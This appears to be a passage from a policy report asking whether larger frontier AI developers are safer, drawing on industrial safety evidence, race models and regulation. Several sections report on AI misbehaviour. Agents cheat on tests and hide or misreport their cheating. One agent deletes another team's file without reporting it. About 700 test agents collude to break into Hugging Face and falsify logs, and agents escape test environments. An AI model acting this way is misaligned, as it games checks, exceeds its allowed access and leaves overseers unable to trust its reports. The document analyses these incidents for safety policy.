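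The index resembles the surveys of safety practices in small businesses because it mostly records what companies say they do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how eight companies test their models for dangerous abilities. It credits Anthropic with running its final tests on the version of the model it released, but notes that the company concentrated on biological risks and did not test for chemical ones. A company that does the same work as another but publishes less about it may get a lower grade. The grades also cover models that the companies have since replaced, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

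### How often AI agents cheat in tests

In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test covers agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Gray Swan ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and counted how often each one cheated, for instance by tampering with the system that scored it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

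| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These data are better than the trucking records in one way. They are rates rather than counts, and the scenarios were the same for every model, so no developer looks safe just because its models do easier work.

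But the results are for individual models, and models from one company can differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 55 percentage points apart, compared with 62 points between the best and worst of all the models. Google ranks ahead of xAI based on Neon but behind it based on Flash. Similarly, RAND found that the largest manufacturing companies had very different death rates at their small and large sites.

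A fair average for a company would weight each model by how much customers use it. If Google's customers gave 90% of their tasks to Flash and 10% to Neon, they would encounter cheating in about 57% of tasks like these. With the shares reversed, the figure would be about 13%. Gray Swan's scores alone are not enough to determine which figure is closer to the truth.

Some of the smaller gaps may also be due to chance. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, and the top of that range is close to Neon's score of 8.0%. The gap between the leading models and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, so it is not fully independent of the companies it ranks.

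The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A model from Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, did very badly on this test. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons broke through Neon's safeguards 5.7% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% of the time.

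If attempts were independent, 100 attempts on Astra would have a 76% chance of at least one success, compared with 44% for 10 attempts on Neon. A widely used model could therefore do more harm than a less popular one with weaker safeguards, because it is exposed to more attempts.

The two leading companies ranked in the opposite order in earlier tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which looked for cheating when it tested models' hacking ability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 12.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. If the runs were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time between two models that cheat equally often. Gray Swan tested newer models on different tasks, so OpenAI may have improved, or its models may cheat more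 on hacking tasks.

AISI also asked models whether they had done anything prohibited. The models often failed to mention their cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. A developer that relied on its models' own accounts would face the same underreporting as a regulator that relies on employers to report injuries.

Records from everyday use are much weaker evidence than either set of tests. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, 121 of them severe. Nobody has verified these reports, and many come from websites popular with programmers. They also cannot be turned into rates, because there is no measure of exposure.

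It is also uncertain how well minor cheating predicts serious accidents. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that it does. Faisal cites research, published by Anthropic in August, which found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. This is better evidence than BP's managers had for relying on injury rates, but it does not show how large the risk of a serious accident is.

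### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

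On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but still took part.

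The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. They did this because they expected the scoring system to check how they had reached their answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

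The three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although those agents were often unreliable. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text.

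This incident is harder to count than a truck crash because it could be counted as one accident or 700. Fewer than 4% of the agents attacked Hugging Face, but they influenced one another, so that figure is not the chance that an agent working alone would attack.

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure test environments and hacked into companies. Anthropic disclosed its incidents to investors. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent further incidents as agents become more capable.

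Gray Swan's scores may still be useful even though the two companies that scored best, OpenAI and Anthropic, had incidents in July. The agents in those incidents included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, while Gray Swan tested newer ones. OpenAI and Anthropic may also run more agents than their competitors, or be more likely to discover and disclose incidents. Nobody can calculate an accident rate without knowing how many hours each company's agents ran.

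### Pauses in training

A company shows more commitment to safety when it gives up sales or time than when it publishes a policy. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026, while Anthropic saw no need to pause. OpenAI's pause came only a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, so it does not show whether OpenAI would give up training time without a serious incident.

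In the post that proposed its compute measurements, Anthropic noted that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for coordination on the pace of frontier AI development. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company to verify its safety practices and report incidents.

Without such evaluators, outsiders mostly learn about a developer's restraint from the developer itself. A competitor could have cancelled a dangerous model without telling anyone, or could have failed to test one well enough to find the problem.

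### Too few companies to test for a link

Even perfect data on these companies would show little about how size relates to safety, because there are so few of them. Suppose a researcher ranks five developers by size and by safety. Five companies can be ordered in 120 ways, so if size and safety are unrelated, the chance that the two rankings match exactly or are exact opposites is 2 in 120, or 1.7%. That is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

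Any other result misses the threshold. If two neighbouring companies swap places in an otherwise perfect ranking, the chance of a match at least that close, in either direction, is 10 in 120, or 8.3%. With six companies, that chance would be only 1.7%. But the researcher would have to choose one score for each company, and using Flash instead of Neon for Google could alone change the result.

Gray Swan's 20 models do not solve this problem, because models from the same developer share its staff, methods and data. Having several size measures to choose from also makes a false result more likely. A researcher who tried five unrelated measures and reported only the best one would have about an 8% chance of finding a perfect match by luck. Staff, sales and valuation are correlated, so the chance would be lower than that, but still above the 1.7% for a single measure.

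Following each developer over time would avoid comparing different companies. The cheating rate of Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Claude Opus 5.5. In 2026 the company was both growing very quickly and learning more about how to train its models, so we can't tell how much its growth contributed to the improvement.

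## How far the industrial findings carry over to frontier AI

There are too few frontier AI developers to test directly whether the larger ones are safer. Researchers can still ask whether the causes that made size affect safety in mines, factories and oil fields also operate at AI companies. Several do, but they often depend on something other than company size.

### Fixed costs

Safety work on an AI model can protect every user at once, whereas a trucking company with 5,000 trucks has to buy 5,000 sets of brakes. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons does the work once, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

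Suppose thorough testing costs $200 million a year. That is 20% of revenue for a start-up with $1 billion in sales, about 0.3% for Anthropic, and under 0.1% for Alphabet. The start-up might skip some tests to save money, but Anthropic and Alphabet could afford all of them.

Most of the industrial evidence compares tiny sites or firms with large ones, so it is little help in comparing Anthropic with Alphabet. McManus and Schaur found no clear effect of import competition at plants with more than 250 workers, and Anthropic has 5,300. Kleindorfer and colleagues did find lower accident risk at the largest chemical companies, but that estimate probably depends on a few companies.

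Some safety costs also grow with use. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors, so the compute needed for monitoring doubles when the amount of work doubles.

Safety may also get harder as models improve. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, each developer divides its compute between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

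safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

"Safety" here means the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how much the developer gains from extra compute. If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α−θβ).

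If α and β are both 0.5, a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster (odds of 9 to 1) would raise that chance to 91% by doubling its compute when θ is 0.5. When θ is 2, doubling compute would lower the chance to 86%, even though the developer would spend twice as much on safety. Nobody has measured θ for catastrophic risks, so even the direction of this size effect is unknown.

### Liability and the ratio of assets to harm

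How strongly a company's assets encourage it to take care depends on how large they are relative to the harm it could cause. A developer worth $1 trillion that could do $10 trillion of damage is in the same position as a $10 million firm that could do $100 million, because each could pay for only a tenth of the damage. The table shows how much of the harm two developers could pay for.

| Harm | Developer with $10 billion | Developer with $1 trillion |
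|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | All | All |
| $500 billion | 2% | All |
| $10 trillion | 0.1% | 10% |

Firm size matters most for harm in the hundreds of billions. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that a swarm of AI agents could do damage on this scale within six to twelve months.

Both developers would be judgment-proof in a $10 trillion disaster, but the richer one would still have more reason to take care. Suppose a precaution would cut the annual chance of such a disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would be worth $50 billion a year to society, $5 billion to the developer with $1 trillion and $50 million to the one with $10 billion. If it costs $10 billion a year, neither developer will buy it. If the disaster killed most of humanity, no courts would remain to award damages.

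A company's market value also overstates what it could pay after a disaster, because that value is largely future profits that the disaster might destroy. Anthropic's cash, for example, would cover only about a quarter of a $500 billion loss.

Victims also have to prove who harmed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread widely, appears late or is hard to trace. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack may never learn which model the attacker used. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that one proposed framework for frontier AI states liability only as a principle and does not turn it into a workable standard.

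*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying the nuclear industry's liability rules. AI developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a limit, and the law would require them to insure against that liability. American reactor owners must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total coverage to roughly $16 billion. This gives each owner a financial reason to care about the others' safety.

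The industrial comparison is useful, but AI has far fewer companies to share the cost of a disaster. If five developers split a $500 billion loss equally, each would owe $100 billion. Insurers worldwide paid about $140 billion for all natural disasters in 2024, so they could not cover much of such a loss either. The Texas insurance law worked partly because insurers could judge drillers by their records, whereas AI developers have short records and rapidly changing products. Insurance therefore looks more promising for accidents costing a few billion dollars than for the disasters that worry people most.

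### Reputation and cash

Many AI customers are businesses that can test a model and switch to another, so they may punish poor quality faster than airline passengers or patients do. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic was founded to make AI companies compete on safety. But the victims of a cyberattack by AI agents, like the neighbours of a chemical plant, may not be the company's customers.

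The findings on cash carry over more easily. A developer with lease commitments as large as Anthropic's could come under pressure to cut testing if its sales were lower than expected, while Google could draw on its advertising income. Google's advantage would come from having another profitable business, which most large companies have but a large AI start-up may not.

### Hazard, complexity and distance

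Larger chemical plants usually hold more dangerous chemicals, which explained much of their higher accident risk. The AI equivalent of those chemicals is the capability of a company's models. Training the most capable models takes so much compute that tiny companies rarely have them. Among frontier developers, though, capability does not follow headcount. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as winning the AI race in September 2026, when it had far fewer employees than Alphabet. The OECD reports that companies have repeatedly overtaken each other in capability, although a few firms control much of the compute, data and skills.

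Capability can therefore distort comparisons by size. A small company that adapts last year's models may have fewer serious incidents than a frontier developer simply because its models can do less damage. Even small differences in capability could matter a lot. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that danger rises steeply as AI begins to automate AI research. In its main scenario, this period lasts 18 months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

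Perrow's argument about complexity also applies to AI, but the relevant measure is the number of agents that can interact. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated before the Hugging Face break-in, which allows about 719,000 possible pairs. A company with a small staff can run 1,200 agents.

Frontier developers have few sites compared with oil companies, so their leaders may be physically close to the research. But when AI agents do much of the work, managers depend on the agents' own reports, and the UK's AI Security Institute found that models often failed to mention their cheating. BP's directors, by contrast, had human employees who could say in a survey that they feared a catastrophe.

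### Choosing a measure of exposure

Which AI developer has the higher accident rate can depend on whether incidents are measured per task or per user. Suppose one developer has 500 million users whose agents perform 10 billion tasks a year and cause 50 serious incidents, while a rival has 20 million users, 1 billion tasks and 4 incidents. The larger developer has the higher rate per task (5 incidents per billion, compared with 4) but the lower rate per user (0.1 per million, compared with 0.2).

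Users are a reasonable denominator for harm from ordinary conversations, such as bad medical advice. Tasks or hours of work suit accidents caused by agents. Neither covers danger that arises before a model has customers, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Training runs would be a better denominator for that, but one run can be far more dangerous than another.

None of these works for a catastrophe that can happen only once. If developers had completed 100 major training runs without one, the risk per run could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, the next 100 runs would have a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even this estimate assumes that future models are no more dangerous than past ones.

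The combined risk from all developers matters more to the public than the risk from any one company. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 4.9% a year. A single developer would have to be nearly five times as dangerous as each of the five to pose the same risk. But if only the company that wins the race can cause a catastrophe, five equally careful developers pose a total risk of 1%. Jensen and colleagues analyse both cases, and some of their conclusions differ between the two.

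### What regulation would supply

Shared rules probably narrow the safety differences between airlines and between drug companies. AI developers face much weaker controls, so differences between them could be larger. *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Hunt, 2020) studied how aviation adopted AI and found caution instead of a race to cut corners. But aircraft makers need a regulator's approval before they can sell a design, so aviation shows little about how unregulated developers would behave.

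The European Union has gone furthest in regulating frontier AI. Article 55 of its AI Act makes developers of the most powerful general-purpose models evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). According to The Next Web, since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines that grow with sales are harder for large companies to ignore. A 3% fine would have cost BP about $8.5 billion after Texas City, compared with the $21 million it initially faced.

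In early December 2026, members of the US Congress were discussing three main bills, none of which had become law. The table's description of these bills comes from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Law or bill | Who would test models | Power to stop a model | Closest parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers; the Commission can also test | The Commission can restrict sales | Minimum standards for drug factories |
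| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Private safety audits |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before release | Drug approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government could block release; tests also required before internal use | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |

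The SAFE AI Act most closely matches the dangers seen so far, because a model can do harm before anyone sells it. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

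Many existing rules require less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are written plans for managing serious risks. The weakness of this approach, as the surveys of small businesses show, is that a company can have written safety rules and still do dangerous work. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

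Having few developers makes it easier to inspect each one closely. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with roughly five developers, government tests could be faster and more independent than private ones. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Merlin Stein and colleagues, 2024) draws on audits in nine other fields and similarly recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical AI audits. It estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff.

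Having few developers also gives each one more political influence. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, a casualty threshold higher than the 29 miners killed in the Upper Big Branch explosion.

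### Models of an AI race

Imports and price competition harmed safety in some industries by reducing firms' profits. The usual worry about AI is instead that developers may neglect safety because the first to build a very powerful system could gain enormously.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

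Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases have a probability of 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

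s = μ/(en)

chance of disaster = 1 − μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is above 1, where e is enmity and n is the number of teams, teams choose complete safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving enmity to 0.5 reduces the chance to zero with two teams and 60% with five. Lower enmity can therefore reduce the danger even without mergers.

More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. When e is 0.5 and μ is 5, skill matters much more than cutting corners, and the model's formula gives a 3.0% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five. When μ is 1, the chance instead rises from 56% to 72%. The case for fewer developers therefore depends partly on how much time a company gains by skipping precautions.

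Jensen and colleagues let companies differ in more ways and solve their model by computer. A company's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so a company that performs twice as well as its only rival has a 67% chance of winning, and one that performs ten times as well has a 91% chance. A company with a huge advantage, such as very cheap compute, can win easily and still spend heavily on safety. But a modest advantage can make things worse, because the leader still faces pressure and its rival may cut corners to keep up. Helping a slightly more safety-conscious company can backfire in the same way.

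Companies have less incentive to hold back when a catastrophe would harm all of them, whoever caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how the danger can stop affecting each company's decision. If a rival will build the same dangerous system anyway, a company that stays out faces the same catastrophe but gives up its chance at the rewards. In mining, by contrast, an owner who closes a dangerous mine avoids the cost of an explosion there.

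*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead companies to release products too early in an attempt to be first, but can also lead them to wait and learn from a rival's experience. The incentive to rush is stronger when companies use similar technology.

Gan's scenario illustrates how much the number of developers might matter. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between the figures is more useful than the figures themselves. Having two developers instead of three reduces the risk by 22 percentage points. If all three keep to the same limit on research compute, the risk falls by 69 points, to about 6%. If only one of them does, it falls by 18 points.

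None of the industrial studies tests these models, because none examines a race for a single large prize. The studies show that pressure can make companies less careful, but not how strong the effect would be in AI.

### The case for more developers

A single developer's mistake could affect everyone who uses AI. Suppose ten developers each serve a tenth of all users, and each has an independent 5% chance a year of releasing a model with a serious hidden flaw. In a given year, the chance that at least one of them does this is about 40%. If one equally careful developer served everyone, the chance would be only 5%, but the flaw would reach all users.

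Which arrangement is better depends on how far the harm can spread. If a flaw hurts only the developer's own users, the average harm is the same either way, but having ten developers avoids the worst outcome, which the cisplatin shortage warns of. If any of the ten could cause a global catastrophe, the country with ten developers faces eight times the risk. People who worry mainly about unreliable products and people who worry mainly about losing control of AI can therefore reach opposite conclusions about mergers from the same figures.

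Having several developers may provide less protection than expected. If they use similar data and training methods, their models could have the same flaw, just as three drug companies can all depend on one ingredient factory.

Rivals can also check each other's work. Felstead describes a 2025 trial in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Rivals give worried employees another place to work, too. Several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, and one of them, Jan Leike, joined Anthropic. If the two companies merged, a threat to leave would be less effective, as it was for Kentucky miners with only one employer nearby.

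The Civitas Institute, a research centre at the University of Texas, argues that protecting established companies from competition serves the public badly, and that customers are becoming better informed about AI risks. This argument is good when customers bear the risks themselves, but much weaker when the risks fall on others, because a customer has little reason to pay more for a model that protects strangers.

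### Mergers, cooperation, thresholds and insurance

Race models give some support for mergers, but the industrial evidence gives little. Railroads may have become safer as their industry consolidated, while fast-growing trucking firms and airlines had trouble keeping up with their own growth. A merger between AI developers would also combine their compute. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per company always bring powerful AI sooner, but whether they make it more dangerous depends on the number of companies. Dziuda, who co-created the model, suggests in UChicago Harris (2026) limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Jensen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because a merger that produced only a modest lead could intensify the race.

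Cooperating on safety could bring some of the same benefits without creating a larger company. Felstead lists several forms, including testing each other's models, sharing reports of accidents and near misses, pooling compute for safety work, and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Sharing accident reports would be useful even if companies never agreed on how fast to develop AI, since a developer could fix a weakness reported by another before its own agents exploited it.

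An agreement to slow down is legally riskier. American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, and a slower pace means customers wait longer for better models. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both called for slower development in September 2026, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging an illegal agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint quotes the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that companies would need an exemption from competition law to coordinate on pace.

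*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss pace in private could also discuss prices. But companies can also have an honest reason to want common rules. Bueno de Mesquita argues that such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A government limit on pace, as the SAFE AI Act would allow, could reduce that pressure without leaving the companies to police themselves.

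Size thresholds determine which companies a law covers. For instance, the draft Great American AI Act would make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax. This spares small businesses that could not afford the paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without selling a product. A threshold based on capability or training compute would be closer to EPA's chemical thresholds, which depend on what a plant stores rather than its revenue. Developers might keep their models just below the limit, as some chemical plants did with their stocks, but that would at least reduce the hazard.

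The ratings in the table describe how well each cause carries over to comparisons between frontier developers.

| Cause | Transfer | Main reason | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | Weak | Every frontier developer can already afford the main safety measures | Mergers would add little; sharing tests and research would help smaller companies |
| Limited liability | Strong | The ratio of assets to harm matters for any company | Compulsory insurance could help with moderate losses; the worst harms need direct regulation |
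| Reputation | Partial | Customers can switch, but many potential victims are not customers | Publish accidents and test results; do not rely on customers to protect the public |
| Cash shortage and gambling | Partial | Developers have huge commitments, but some have other income | Check how a merger is financed; a debt-funded one could reduce safety |
| Hazard in one place | Strong | More capable models can do more harm | Base thresholds on capability or compute instead of revenue |
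| Complexity | Partial | Danger grows with interacting agents, not with staff | Apply rules to small companies that run many agents |
| Distance from the work | Partial | Managers depend on reports from agents that may hide mistakes | Let rivals or outside evaluators test models |
| Regulators' attention | Partial | A few companies are easy to inspect, but most American proposals are not yet law | Put government evaluators inside developers |
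| Political influence | Strong | A few rich companies can shape the rules | Treat mergers and exemptions from competition law with caution |
| Market concentration | Partial | Fewer rivals may ease a race but make one failure more harmful | Prefer common safety rules and cooperation to mergers |
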